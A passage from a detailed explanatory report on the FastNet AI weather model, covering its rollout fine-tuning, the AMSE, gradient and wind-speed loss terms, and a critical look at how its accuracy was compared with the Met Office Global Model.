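Fine-tuning on rollouts makes the double penalty worse. At six hours, a front is usually close to where the model puts it. At 42 hours its position is much less certain, so a loss function that includes the 42-hour forecast encourages blurring. FastNet uses the same network at every step, and its inputs do not include the lead time, so blurring that reduces the loss on day two can also affect the six-hour forecast.

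Daub and colleagues measured the trade-off by testing their models at successive stages of fine-tuning. They measured the error in 850 hPa temperature at lead times from 6 hours to 10 days. For the O96 model, they also measured blurring by comparing the forecasts' power spectra (the amount of variation at each spatial scale) with the real ones for mid-latitude features 200 to 2,000 km in size.

At first, longer rollouts in training reduced the error at longer lead times, as the developers wanted, but slightly increased it at 6 hours and later at 24 hours as well. The exception was the O96 model's first extra step, which slightly improved even the 6-hour forecast. Daub and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still have learned more from the single-step task in pre-training. If so, the 150 epochs in *FastNet* would make sense.

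The gains stopped at about seven steps. With longer rollouts, the O96 model's error at 72 hours began to rise and its error at longer lead times roughly levelled off. Until then, blurring had increased steadily with each added step and had improved the scores, as expected from the double penalty. Now it increased much faster, with no further benefit. The paper's text and captions differ by a step or two on where this change occurs, but the developers settled on seven steps, or 42 hours.

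By this measure, blurring within a single forecast from the O96 model grew quickly over the first two days and only slowly after that.

The experiment does not prove that seven steps is the right number for every purpose. The accuracy scores cover only one variable at one level. Each stage also continued from the one before, so the results cannot separate the effect of longer rollouts from that of more training. Daub and colleagues suggest that the rise in both kinds of error at the longest rollouts may indicate a failure in training, which a different learning rate might have avoided.

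Other models have different limits. Daub and colleagues note that Keisler's model, which has a similarly detailed grid, kept improving with training rollouts of up to twelve steps, though four steps were nearly as good. ArchesWeather, an AI model with a 1.5° grid, benefited from training on rollouts of up to four days, which is only four steps because each step covers a day. The useful rollout length may therefore depend on the number of steps as well as the hours they cover.

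### Why the developers preferred the coarser grid

The developers chose the O96 model over one with grid points three times closer together. The coarser model scored best in their tests and let them try new ideas with less computing power. Most of the experiments in *FastNet* would have needed far more computing power on the finer grid.

However, the tests were not well suited to showing what a finer grid can do. Daub and colleagues converted all forecasts to a 1.5° grid, with points about 170 km apart at the equator, before scoring them. This is coarser than either FastNet grid, so the conversion removed most of the extra detail in the N320 forecasts. The developers had also refined the N320 model less. They stopped fine-tuning it at seven steps, while it was still improving, and a different way of linking its grid to the mesh would have lowered its errors by a few per cent.

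The result is therefore better evidence of how to use a limited training budget in 2025 than of which grid is best for forecasting. Chappell and colleagues went back to N320 for the global part of the experimental UK configuration of October 2026, but trained the network on O96 first. The two global stages, on data from 1980 to 2022, took 540 and 720 GPU-hours. That is well under half the GPU-hours used to pre-train the earlier N320 model, although the newer model has a different design and ran on newer, faster chips.

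## How did the developers make its forecasts more physically realistic?

FastNet 1.1 computes a forecast the same way version 1.0 does, but its developers trained it with a different loss function. They made three changes, each aimed at a fault that many AI weather models share: blurring, a honeycomb pattern that comes from the network's mesh, and winds that are too weak. As *FastNet* describes, the developers tried each change separately on the O96 grid and then combined them. They compared the results with a baseline model they had trained on mean squared error (MSE) alone.

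### Separating strength from position

MSE encourages blurring because it penalises a misplaced storm twice. To avoid this, a loss function must measure errors in the strength of forecast features separately from errors in their position. FastNet's developers adopted the adjusted mean squared error (AMSE), which Subich and colleagues had designed for this purpose.

The calculation first splits a weather map into waves of different lengths, much as a recording can be split into low and high notes. Mathematicians call waves on a sphere spherical harmonics, which is why *FastNet* uses the name "modified spherical harmonic loss". Each wave has a wavenumber, k, roughly the number of crests that fit around the globe. Waves with k = 10 are about 4,000 km long, the scale of a large weather system, and waves with k = 100 are about 400 km long.

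Power and coherence then describe the forecast at each wavenumber. Power measures how strong the waves are, and its square root is their amplitude. A blurred forecast has too little power at high wavenumbers. Coherence is the correlation between the forecast waves and the real ones. A forecast can have the right power at every scale but low coherence if it puts all its storms in the wrong places.

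Write P for the power of the forecast, Q for the power of the real weather and C for the coherence. Subich and colleagues show that the squared error at one wavenumber is

MSE = (√P − √Q)² + 2√(PQ) × (1 − C)

The first term is the error in strength and the second is the error in pattern. If C is less than 1, a model can reduce the second term simply by weakening its forecast, because a smaller P makes √(PQ) smaller. To prevent this, the researchers replaced √(PQ) with the larger of the two powers:

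AMSE = (√P − √Q)² + 2 max(P, Q) × (1 − C)

Once a forecast is weaker than the real weather, weakening it further no longer reduces the second term, because Q is the larger power and the model cannot change it. The model can then reduce that term only by improving the coherence.

For example, suppose the real weather has a power of 1 at some scale, and the model can predict the pattern with a coherence of only 0.5.

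| Forecast | Amplitude | Power | MSE | AMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the real strength | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| The real strength | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One and a half times the real strength | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The half-strength forecast scores better on MSE, and the full-strength one scores better on AMSE. AMSE also penalises exaggerated features more heavily than MSE does. At full strength the two measures are equal, and both would fall to 0.4 if the coherence rose to 0.8.

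Subich and colleagues tested AMSE by retraining GraphCast for about 26 GPU-days. In the original model's five-day forecasts, waves shorter than about 1,250 km had lost more than a quarter of their power. The researchers give 160 km as the equivalent limit for the retrained model, but they used a different criterion because that model smoothed its forecasts only slightly. The 160 km figure is the scale below which its long-range forecasts had too much power instead of too little.

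### Fitting the new loss function to FastNet

FastNet's developers had to adapt the method because their software for splitting maps into waves requires a regular latitude–longitude grid. At each training step, they convert both the forecast and the ERA5 data from the O96 grid to a 1° grid.

They also added two sets of weights to the AMSE, which originally had no adjustable settings. The first set balances the variables. Geopotential has over a million times more power at the largest scales than at the smallest, but for humidity the ratio is only about a thousand. Without a correction, training gave too much weight to humidity and north–south winds and too little to temperature and geopotential. The developers divided each variable's AMSE by its value between real weather maps six hours apart.

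The second set gives more weight to small scales. For features between about 5,000 and 1,000 km long, power falls roughly with the cube of the wavenumber, so errors in fine detail barely affect an unweighted total. The developers made the weights grow with wavenumber, but large weather systems still contribute the most.

The developers applied AMSE only after the model had finished its ordinary fine-tuning with MSE. The extra training used single six-hour steps for about five passes through the data, then rollouts of 2, 4, 8 and 12 steps for about one pass each. Subich and colleagues had also used AMSE only for fine-tuning, after seeing that a model quickly adjusts how much it smooths each scale. They suggest that AMSE might also work from the start of training, but testing this would take a lot of computing. Early smoothing might help a model learn faster.

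### What the sharper model gained

Both FastNet models had about the right power in large weather systems. At smaller scales, where the baseline's forecasts blurred, the AMSE model kept much more of its power, and that power changed less as the forecast went on.

Its RMSE was only a few per cent higher than the baseline's, although in the worked example restoring the full strength raises the squared error at that scale by a third. The overall increase was probably small partly because the blurred scales contain little of the total power. If power falls with the cube of the wavenumber, waves 1,000 km long have only a 64th of the power of waves 4,000 km long. Scoring on a 1.5° grid also hid some of the fine detail.

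The developers then looked at Hurricane Ian, which struck Cuba and the south-eastern United States in September 2022, a year that was not in FastNet's training data. The forecasts were for 18:00 Universal Time on 28 September, near the hurricane's peak, as it reached Florida. The baseline forecast much weaker winds about 1.5 km up than actually occurred and smoothed out the centre of the storm. The AMSE model preserved more of the hurricane's structure and forecast its peak winds more accurately from about five days ahead.

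Neither model made the pressure at the centre low enough. The developers think the coarse grid is probably the cause, because points 104 km apart are too widely spaced to show the core of a hurricane properly. The GraphCast experiment gives this some support. Subich and colleagues tested their retrained model, which uses a grid about four times finer, on tropical cyclones from June to September 2022. Its winds and central pressures were about as good as those in the ECMWF data they used as the truth, although those data also made the storms somewhat too weak. The retraining did not change the accuracy of the storms' predicted positions, which depend mostly on much larger air currents.

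One hurricane is limited evidence, so FastNet's developers also examined the strongest winds of 2022. They selected the places and times where ERA5 winds at 850 hPa exceeded 30 m/s, the top 0.5 per cent, and compared each model's errors in three-day forecasts of wind and sea-level pressure. Both models predicted pressure reasonably well but tended to underestimate the winds. Part of that underestimate comes from the selection, because imperfect forecasts will usually be too low when a test includes only cases in which the real wind was extreme.

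More tellingly, the baseline more often made the pressure too low and the wind too weak at the same time. This is physically odd, because a deeper low normally has a steeper pressure slope and therefore stronger winds. The AMSE model more often made the low too shallow and the wind too weak, which is at least physically consistent with a weaker storm. It also predicted winds that were too strong more often than the baseline did. The developers call these differences subtle, and the two models' overall error patterns looked very similar.

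### A honeycomb in the forecast

AMSE did not fix another fault, which was that both models had more power than ERA5 near a wavenumber of 100. The excess was most visible in geopotential and grew with lead time. It also distorted a single score that the developers had calculated for how far each power spectrum was from the real one. For some variables, this score improved as the forecast went on, because blurring removed power at small scales while the artificial patterns added it, and the two faults partly cancelled out. When the developers counted only wavenumbers up to 50, the score got worse with lead time, as they had expected.

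The excess appeared at a scale of about 2°, close to the distance between the points of FastNet's internal mesh. Maps confirmed the link by showing a honeycomb pattern whose cells matched the positions of the mesh points.

Other models built on meshes have similar problems. *Graph-based Neural Weather Prediction for Limited Area Modeling* (2023) describes circular marks in the forecasts of a regional model based on GraphCast, centred on mesh points with more than eight neighbours. Chappell and colleagues found excess power at mesh scales in their UK forecasts after MSE training, most clearly in rainfall. Noise and blurring can also occur together. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026), Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues found fine-scale noise and large-scale smoothing in the same variables, which notably affected forecasts of the windstorm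 Poly.

FastNet's developers kept their mesh and added horizontal gradients to the loss function, whereas the regional model's developers responded by redesigning its mesh. A gradient is the rate at which something changes from place to place, such as how steeply pressure falls towards a storm. The training software, not the network, calculates the east–west and north–south gradients in both the forecast and ERA5, then adds the squared differences between them to the loss.

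Gradients expose small ripples that hardly affect the ordinary error. The geostrophic wind shows how much they matter. This is the idealised wind that would blow if the force from differences in pressure exactly balanced the Coriolis effect, the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Its two components are

west–east wind = −(1/f) × northward gradient of geopotential

south–north wind = (1/f) × eastward gradient of geopotential

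where f depends on latitude and is about 0.00011 per second at 50° north. Suppose the forecast adds a ripple 400 km long to the 850 hPa level, raising or lowering it by only 2 m. The geostrophic wind then swings by almost 3 m/s in each direction. A ripple of the same height but 4,000 km long would change it by less than 0.3 m/s. The ordinary squared error is the same for both ripples, but the squared error in the gradient is a hundred times larger for the short one.

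Calculating the gradients slowed training by a negligible amount and increased memory use by about 1 per cent or less. Including gradients from the beginning of pre-training worked better than adding them only during fine-tuning. When the developers waited until fine-tuning, RMSE worsened quickly, while the honeycomb faded only after training for about 30 per cent as long as pre-training.

### Storm Ciarán

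The developers tested the change on Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in early November 2023. According to *FastNet*, Charlton-Perez and colleagues had already found in 2024 that other AI models' geostrophic winds for this storm contained artificial structures.

FastNet's baseline had the same problem. In forecasts for midnight on 2 November, when Ciarán was reaching Cornwall, the honeycomb was visible in the geostrophic wind one day ahead and clearer at three and five days. The lines of equal pressure were also unrealistically jagged. The model trained on gradients had no honeycomb even at five days, and its pressure lines were much smoother.

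However, the smoother storm was no more accurately placed, and at long lead times its centre was well to the west of the real one. One storm is not enough to show that the new loss function caused this error, but forecasts from the model trained with it also had a higher RMSE than the baseline's over the whole of 2022.

The excess power near a wavenumber of 100 also almost disappeared from the 2022 spectra for most variables, although a little remained in geopotential. The developers had suspected that the architecture caused this excess, which appeared with both MSE and AMSE. The gradient experiment suggests that the mesh tends to produce the excess but that suitable training can suppress most of it.

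### Winds that are too weak

If the wind's direction is uncertain, a model can lower the squared error of the west–east and south–north components by predicting a weaker wind.

Suppose the wind is certain to blow at 20 m/s, but is equally likely to come from 60° north or 60° south of due west. Its west–east component will be 10 m/s in either case, and its north–south component will be about 17 m/s, either northwards or southwards. A forecast of 20 m/s from due west has a squared error of 10² + 300 = 400. A forecast of 10 m/s from due west has a squared error of only 300, even though its speed is half the true speed.

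FastNet's developers removed this incentive by judging speed and direction separately. The training software converts each pair of components, u and v, into a speed, s = √(u² + v²), and a direction, expressed as the pair u/s and v/s. In the example, both forecasts now have the same error in direction, but the forecast of 20 m/s has no error in speed and the forecast of 10 m/s has a large one. As with longitude, using a pair of numbers avoids the jump from 359° to 0°, which would make training less stable.

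Only the loss function uses speed and direction, while the network still receives and predicts the two wind components. The developers gave errors in speed five times the weight of errors in either of the two direction values, reasoning that wind speed usually matters more than exact direction in a damaging storm.

They compared the results with ERA5 for 2022. In six-hour forecasts of wind at 10 m, the baseline predicted near-calm conditions far too often. The new version largely corrected this and predicted more strong winds, so its distribution of wind speeds was closer to ERA5's. It still tended to underestimate wind speeds, but by less than the baseline. Both versions predicted too few of the strongest winds.

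Forecasts of wind direction improved in light winds and got worse in strong ones, which the developers attribute to the extra weight on speed. Three days ahead, the typical relative errors in both speed and direction were smaller than the baseline's at every level. The abstract's claim that the change "reduces directional bias" is fair in general but omits the poorer direction forecasts in strong winds near the surface. The developers report no separate RMSE scores for the wind change, so its effect on RMSE is unclear.

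### The combined model

Version 1.1 combines all three changes. The model card from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute lists three stages of training.

| Stage | Length of the training forecasts | Main error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 hours | Weighted MSE |
| First fine-tuning | Up to 42 hours | Weighted MSE |
| Second fine-tuning | 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 72 hours | AMSE |

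The card does not say when the gradient and wind terms are added during training. In the gradient experiment, the developers included them from the first stage, and *FastNet* reports that the honeycomb stayed suppressed after AMSE fine-tuning. The combined model showed the same improvement for Storm Ciarán. Its six-hour forecasts of 10 m wind speed and direction were also better than the baseline's, particularly in strong winds. It may therefore have avoided the poorer direction forecasts seen in the separate wind experiment.

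AMSE and the gradient terms each increased RMSE when the developers used them alone, but the combined model's RMSE was very similar to that of a model trained with MSE. The developers had considered two possibilities before they began. After pre-training, many different parameter values might give almost the same MSE, so further training could choose more realistic ones with little increase in error. Alternatively, realism and a low RMSE might unavoidably conflict. The combined result favours the first possibility, at least for scores on a 1.5° grid, but the experiments do not show why RMSE increased less when the developers combined the changes.

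The developers describe the work as a proof of principle. They did not search for the best values for the new loss function's many settings, such as the fivefold weight on wind speed, either for each change alone or for the changes combined. The 2026 journal abstract of *FastNet* gives the same main findings as the 2025 preprint, including that the combined model greatly improves the power spectrum and physical consistency.

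AMSE also has a weakness that better settings may not fix. Each spherical harmonic covers the whole globe, and AMSE compares the total power at each scale regardless of location. Missing detail over the North Atlantic can therefore partly cancel out excess detail over the Pacific. Chappell and colleagues argue that losses of this kind can restore realistic detail but make the positions of individual features less accurate. For their UK forecasts, they developed an alternative based on wavelets, which are short, localised waves.

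### Training on a range of outcomes instead

The developers point to training a model to produce a range of possible forecasts as another way to address blurring. A common loss function for this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two forecasts, it is their average distance from the real outcome minus half the distance between them. The subtraction rewards forecasts for differing from each other.

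Suppose the wind tomorrow will be either 0 or 10 m/s, with equal probability. If both forecasts are 5 m/s, each is wrong by 5 and the distance between them is 0, so the score is 5. If each forecast is instead a random choice between 0 and 10, the average error is still 5, but the average distance between the forecasts is also 5. The score subtracts half that distance from the error, so its expected value is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and lower is better. A model scored this way does best by producing realistic possibilities instead of their average.

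*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compared ten AI weather models and found, as expected, that those trained with MSE lacked power at small scales, while those trained with CRPS or another probabilistic method preserved it.

CRPS does not fully solve the problem, because it usually scores each place separately and so does not ensure that neighbouring places fit together. According to *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, CRPS models tend to produce too little fine detail. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), which describes an AI climate model, reports the opposite problem in a version trained with CRPS alone, whose maps of 500 hPa height had too much small-scale noise after a single day. Both projects added a term to the loss function that compares the forecasts with real weather scale by scale. This supports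 the suggestion in *FastNet* that its changes could be useful in probabilistic models too.

Subich and colleagues regard sharp forecasts and good ensembles as separate problems. To see how AMSE affects an ensemble, they grouped GraphCast forecasts that started at different times but were for the same moment. The AMSE version gave a more realistic spread than the original, and the error of the average forecast changed little.

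### How much physics is in the new loss function?

The Met Office's July 2026 news release makes the developers' use of physics in FastNet sound more extensive than it was. The release says that FastNet tackles blurring by "incorporating physical principles to guide the model during training", and it quotes Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute on "embedding physics within machine learning".

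The new loss function compares forecasts with ERA5, as the old one did, but it measures different properties. The developers used physics to choose these properties. Meteorologists know that the atmosphere has a characteristic amount of variation at each scale, and that winds depend on pressure gradients. But the loss function contains no equation of motion or conservation law. FastNet learned the right amount of variation from the data, and the developers used the equation for geostrophic wind to examine the forecasts, not to train the model.

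The release also says that the method preserves "the correct distribution of energy" across scales. This description is loose because power is closely related to the energy of motion for wind, but for temperature or humidity it only measures how much the values vary.

If a forecast raised the surface pressure by 1 hPa everywhere, it would create about 5 trillion tonnes of air from nothing, roughly 0.1 per cent of the atmosphere. A conservation law would rule this out, but FastNet's loss function would treat it as a small error in pressure. Other researchers have built conservation laws into the model itself. *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes* describes corrections that keep the global totals of dry air, moisture and energy consistent, both in training and when the model makes a forecast, and tests them on an AI model called FuXi. FastNet's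 loss function works only during training, so it cannot correct a forecast that later breaks these laws.

Subich and colleagues are more cautious about their own method. They say a plausible forecast must have the right strength at each scale, but that this is "not a guarantee of complete physical plausibility". *FastNet* describes the changes as a way of building "expert domain knowledge" into AI models, which is closer to what the developers did.

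## How accurate is the global model?

In tests on the weather of 2022, FastNet's forecasts had smaller errors than the Global Model's for most variables and lead times. The main exception was the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, which the Global Model forecast better for the first four to six days. But FastNet started from better information than forecasters have in real time, and several other features of the tests favoured it. The results are good evidence that the two models are similarly accurate on a coarse grid, but weaker evidence that FastNet is more accurate.

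### The test

FastNet's developers scored it with WeatherBench 2, an open-source benchmark for global forecasts up to two weeks ahead. The benchmark's methods closely follow those that the World Meteorological Organization and the main forecasting centres use to check physics-based models (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, *WeatherBench 2*, 2023).

The developers tested FastNet on 2022, a year they had kept out of the training data. They compared its forecasts with those from the Global Model's midnight and noon runs (Universal Time) for the same times, at 12-hour intervals up to seven days ahead. With two comparisons a day, each variable has 730 at each of the 14 lead times. The Global Model's runs ended at seven days, so the test doesn't compare the two models on days eight to ten.

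Before scoring the forecasts, the developers converted them all to a latitude–longitude grid of about 29,000 points, spaced 1.5° apart. The points are closer together near the poles, so the software weights each one by the area it represents. A point at 60° north counts about half as much as one on the equator.

Daub and colleagues express the result for version 1.0 as a relative skill:

(RMSE of the Global Model − RMSE of FastNet) / RMSE of the Global Model

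If the Global Model's temperature forecasts have an RMSE of 2.0 °C and FastNet's have 1.8 °C, the relative skill is 0.1, meaning FastNet's error is 10 per cent lower.

### Results against the Global Model

Daub and colleagues compared FastNet 1.0 with the Global Model on six variables. FastNet had a lower RMSE at every lead time for five of them: temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up), air temperature at 2 m, sea-level pressure, and the two components of the wind at 10 m. For the sixth, geopotential at 500 hPa, the Global Model was better up to 96 hours and FastNet was better after that.

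FastNet's lead was generally largest for forecasts about 48 hours ahead. Daub and colleagues link this to the fine-tuning, which used forecasts of up to about 48 hours. If they are right, the lead should peak later in version 1.1, which was trained on forecasts of up to 72 hours.

*FastNet*, the paper on version 1.1, repeats the comparison for several newer models on the same O96 grid, including the MSE baseline, the AMSE model and version 1.1.

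| | Version 1.0 | Newer models with MSE or AMSE | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential | Global Model better up to 4 days | Global Model better up to 6 days | Global Model better at "earlier lead times" |
| Other variables | FastNet better at all lead times | FastNet better at all lead times | FastNet better in most cases |
| Reference for the Global Model | Its own analysis | ERA5 | ERA5 |

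The model trained with gradients alone had a worse RMSE than its MSE-trained counterpart, but still a better one than the Global Model. FastNet's lead therefore does not depend on one training method.

### Why 500 hPa geopotential matters

Air pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hPa, so roughly half of the atmosphere's mass lies below the level where the pressure is 500 hPa. That level is lower where the air below it is cold, because cold air takes up less room. On a winter's day it might be 5,200 m up over Iceland and 5,700 m up over Spain. The geopotential at that level is approximately its height multiplied by the strength of gravity.

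Winds at this level blow roughly along lines of equal height and steer the weather systems beneath them. If a forecast puts a dip in the 500 hPa level too far west, the storm ahead of it may reach Ireland earlier than forecast. Rasp and colleagues chose 500 hPa geopotential as one of their headline scores because it is a particularly good guide to how weather develops outside the tropics. The Global Model's lead here is therefore more important than a lead on one variable out of six might seem.

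The developers suspect that FastNet's weakness comes from its loss function, which weights an error in 2 m air temperature 12 times as heavily as a comparable error in 500 hPa geopotential. Training could therefore reduce the loss much more by improving temperature near the ground.

The weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because FastNet's developers took their weighting scheme from GraphCast, which did beat ECMWF's physics-based model on geopotential. GraphCast also has a finer grid, 37 levels instead of 13 and a second starting state, and any of these could help.

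### Anomaly correlation

RMSE measures the size of the errors. Daub and colleagues also used the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), which measures how well a forecast predicts the pattern of departures from normal. Normal is the climatology, the average for each place, date and time of day over many years (1990 to 2019 in WeatherBench 2).

Write f for the forecast at a grid point, o for the analysis, c for the climatology and w for the area weight. The ACC of one forecast map is

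ACC = Σ w(f − c)(o − c) / √(Σ w(f − c)² × Σ w(o − c)²)

where each sum runs over all the grid points. The software then averages the result over all the forecasts in the year. A score of 1 means that the forecast departures match the real pattern perfectly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the forecast has the pattern exactly reversed. Subtracting the climatology matters because any forecast can get some credit for predicting that Madrid will be warmer than Leeds.

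The table shows two temperature forecasts for three cities, which have equal weight.

| | Leeds | Paris | Madrid | RMSE | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for the date | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | | |
| Actual temperature | 12 °C | 14 °C | 21 °C | | |
| Forecast A | 11 °C | 14.5 °C | 20.5 °C | 0.7 °C | 1.00 |
| Forecast B | 12 °C | 14 °C | 19 °C | 1.2 °C | 0.67 |

Forecast A halves every departure from normal but gets the pattern right, so its ACC is perfect. Forecast B is exactly right in two cities but predicts Madrid will be cooler than normal instead of warmer.

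By ECMWF's rule of thumb, a forecast with an ACC below 0.6 is no longer useful for predicting the position of features such as areas of high and low pressure. Forecast B would narrowly pass. The rule concerns large weather systems, so a forecast that passes may still be wrong about showers in a particular town.

Daub and colleagues calculated the ACC of 850 hPa temperature and sea-level pressure for the tropics (30° south to 30° north) and for the rest of each hemisphere. FastNet 1.0 generally scored better than the Global Model in five of the six combinations of variable and region. The exception was sea-level pressure south of 30° south. Like the result for geopotential, this exception concerns the large-scale pressure pattern, not temperature or wind.

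### ECMWF's model and GraphCast

FastNet can be compared with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts as well as with the Global Model. According to Rasp and colleagues, forecasters usually regard ECMWF's forecasts as the best in the world for this range by standard measures. The benchmark uses HRES, the high-resolution version, which has grid points about 9 km apart. Daub and colleagues describe FastNet's RMSE as competitive with that of HRES across a range of variables and lead times.

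In the comparison, GraphCast had the lowest errors, and FastNet was among several AI models whose errors mostly fell between those of GraphCast and HRES. GraphCast took far more computing to train. Its training ran for about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, whereas pre-training FastNet's O96 model took just over two days on eight graphics processors.

### A better starting point

FastNet had an advantage in the tests because it started each forecast from ERA5, while the Global Model started from the analysis that the Met Office had produced at the time. ERA5's estimates for midnight and noon use observations from the next nine hours, whereas ECMWF's live analysis uses observations from only the next three hours, and the Met Office's cut-off is earlier still.

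An experiment with GraphCast gives an idea of how much the later observations help. ERA5's estimates for midnight and noon use observations from up to nine hours later, while those for 6 am and 6 pm use observations from only up to three hours later. Rasp and colleagues report that GraphCast's forecasts from midnight and noon were better, with a difference in RMSE of up to 5 per cent. FastNet's comparison with the Global Model used only forecasts from midnight and noon, so FastNet always had the full nine hours.

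In live use, FastNet would also have to start from analyses unlike those it trained on, because the Met Office produces its analyses with a different model on a finer grid. Developers can reduce this problem with some extra training on live analyses, as GraphCast's and AIFS's developers have done. The problem may be modest even without that training. Google Research, which runs the WeatherBench 2 website, notes that studies of other models trained on ERA5 suggest they still perform well from live analyses.

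ECMWF has also run a set of physics-based forecasts from ERA5, which are a fairer comparison for AI models that start from ERA5. They use the model version that produced the reanalysis, which is older and coarser than HRES, but they use the same advance information as the AI models. Daub and colleagues compared FastNet with the Global Model, HRES and GraphCast, but not with these forecasts.

### What counts as the truth

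Nobody knows the exact state of the whole atmosphere, so a test has to treat some analysis as correct. Daub and colleagues scored FastNet against ERA5 and the Global Model against its own analysis. But the captions in *FastNet* describe all the models as scored against ERA5.

Scoring the Global Model against ERA5 puts it at a disadvantage, because its forecast differs from ERA5 from the start. Suppose the Global Model's own analysis typically differs from ERA5 by 0.5 °C, and this difference is unrelated to the forecast's other errors. If the forecast's RMSE against its own analysis is 1 °C after one day, its RMSE against ERA5 is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 °C, which is 12 per cent higher. If the RMSE has grown to 3 °C after a week, the same difference raises it by only 1.4 per cent. Rasp and colleagues found this pattern in HRES, whose disadvantage was greatest at short lead times. For temperature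 at 2 m, some of the disadvantage persisted at longer lead times.

The Global Model keeps its lead over FastNet in geopotential for six days in one paper and four in the other. The choice of reference cannot explain this difference, because a reference that puts the Global Model at a disadvantage should make FastNet overtake it sooner, not later. The longer training rollouts in *FastNet* are a more likely cause, since Daub and colleagues had found that rollouts beyond seven steps increased errors in three-day temperature forecasts. Neither paper tests this explanation.

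Daub and colleagues used a separate reference for each model, which avoids the unfair start but can hide some of each model's errors. An analysis includes a short forecast from a physics-based model, so it shares some of that model's biases. If the Global Model is always slightly too warm over snow, its analysis may be too warm there as well, and the comparison would miss part of the error. Comparing FastNet with ERA5 has a similar effect, because FastNet learned ERA5's biases in training.

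Weather stations provide a more independent check than analyses. Google Research considers analyses reliable for variables such as 500 hPa geopotential and 850 hPa temperature, but warns that they differ more from observations near the ground, especially in mountains. FastNet's scores for temperature at 2 m and wind at 10 m are therefore less certain than its scores higher in the atmosphere.

Other AI models have lost their lead over physics-based models when checked against station readings. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, of wind at 10 m over California. The AI models did about as well as two global physics-based models and clearly worse than a detailed regional one.

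### Smoothness and the coarse grid

Smooth forecasts score better on RMSE, which gives FastNet an advantage over a physics-based model that keeps its storms sharp. ACC does not remove this advantage, because erasing small, misplaced features from a forecast usually brings its pattern closer to the real one and raises the ACC.

FastNet does worst against the Global Model on geopotential at 500 hPa, which varies mostly over large distances and so has little fine detail to smooth away. This suggests that smoothing contributes to FastNet's lead on other variables. Smoothing probably does not account for the whole lead, because the much sharper AMSE model had an RMSE only a few per cent higher than the MSE model and still beat the Global Model on everything except geopotential.

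The 1.5° grid has two opposite effects on the Global Model's scores. At the latitude of the UK, each 1.5° cell covers about 170 of the Global Model's grid points but fewer than two of FastNet's. Averaging over the cell removes most of the detail that the Global Model provides and FastNet cannot, so the scores don't reflect that detail. But averaging also removes many of the small features that the Global Model put in slightly the wrong place, which lowers its RMSE.

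Rasp and colleagues found that the relative differences between models were consistent across evaluation grids, so evaluating on a finer grid might not change the ranking. They also warn against concluding that high-resolution models are no more accurate than coarser ones. The scores measure how well a model predicts the weather averaged over an area more than 100 km across, so local forecasts, such as the wind in one Scottish glen, need a different test.

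### Raw forecasts and an older rival

The Global Model's scores come from its raw output, but weather services normally correct such output statistically before they publish it. If a model is usually 1 °C too cold in a certain valley, the correction adds 1 °C. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) argues that comparing AI models with raw physics-based forecasts may therefore favour the AI models. FastNet has in effect learned some of these corrections, because it was trained to match ERA5. Correcting both models in the same way before scoring them would be fairer.

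Testing on a single year does not obviously favour either model. Rasp and colleagues consider one year enough for most scores, though not for rare events such as hurricanes. They compared scores for 2018 and 2020 and found that the relative differences between models changed little.

Version 1.0's scores on the test year, 2022, may be slightly too good, because the developers may have chosen the grid and the number of rollout steps partly by how well the model did on that year. Daub and colleagues name no separate year for choosing settings. For *FastNet*, the developers set aside 2021 for such choices.

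The Global Model has also changed since 2022. *New scientific model upgrade is a major step forward* announced the Met Office's first major scientific upgrade to operational weather modelling in more than three years. FastNet's published scores therefore compare it with an older version of the Global Model than forecasters use now.

The tests also leave out some of the weather the public cares about most. Version 1 of FastNet does not forecast rain or cloud, so it offers no alternative to the Global Model for either.

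### "Outperforms" or "comparable"?

Daub and colleagues write that FastNet "surpasses the skill" of the Global Model, and *FastNet* also uses the word "outperform". The Met Office was more cautious in its July 2026 news release, describing FastNet's accuracy as "comparable" to the Global Model's and better "for some metrics". An earlier Met Office progress report called FastNet "comparable" only for some metrics.

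The papers describe the 2022 scores correctly. FastNet had the lower RMSE in most of the comparisons, which is more than "some metrics" implies. But the Met Office's wording is a better guide to what forecasters could expect from FastNet in daily use. The starting state, the raw output and the smoothness of the forecasts all favour FastNet, as does the use of ERA5 to score the Global Model in the later paper. The advance information in ERA5 might improve FastNet's scores by up to 5 per cent, if FastNet benefits as much as GraphCast did. No published test shows how much of FastNet's lead would remain without these advantages.

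Matching the Global Model would still be a considerable achievement for a model that runs on one graphics processor. A fairer test might also confirm that FastNet is ahead on some variables. According to Messori and colleagues, studies broadly show that AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on overall scores. Some of those studies started both kinds of model from the same analysis.

The Met Office is now assessing real-time and past forecasts, and in its daily trial both models start from the same analysis. It publishes maps from the trial, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any accuracy scores. The October 2026 paper by Chappell and colleagues uses readings from 114 UK weather stations, but only to compare differently trained versions of the experimental UK configuration.

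No outside group appears to have published an evaluation of FastNet either. The WeatherBench 2 website describes more than a dozen AI models but not FastNet, and the review of 73 studies by Messori and colleagues does not discuss it. Outside researchers could now test FastNet themselves, because version 1.1 is public and the model card from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute lists benchmarking among the model's intended uses. To compare forecasts of extreme weather, Messori and colleagues recommend starting all models from identical conditions and scoring them against a reference independent of every model, such as weather stations. Testing FastNet this way would remove two of the main doubts about its scores.

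## Can FastNet forecast the UK in fine detail?

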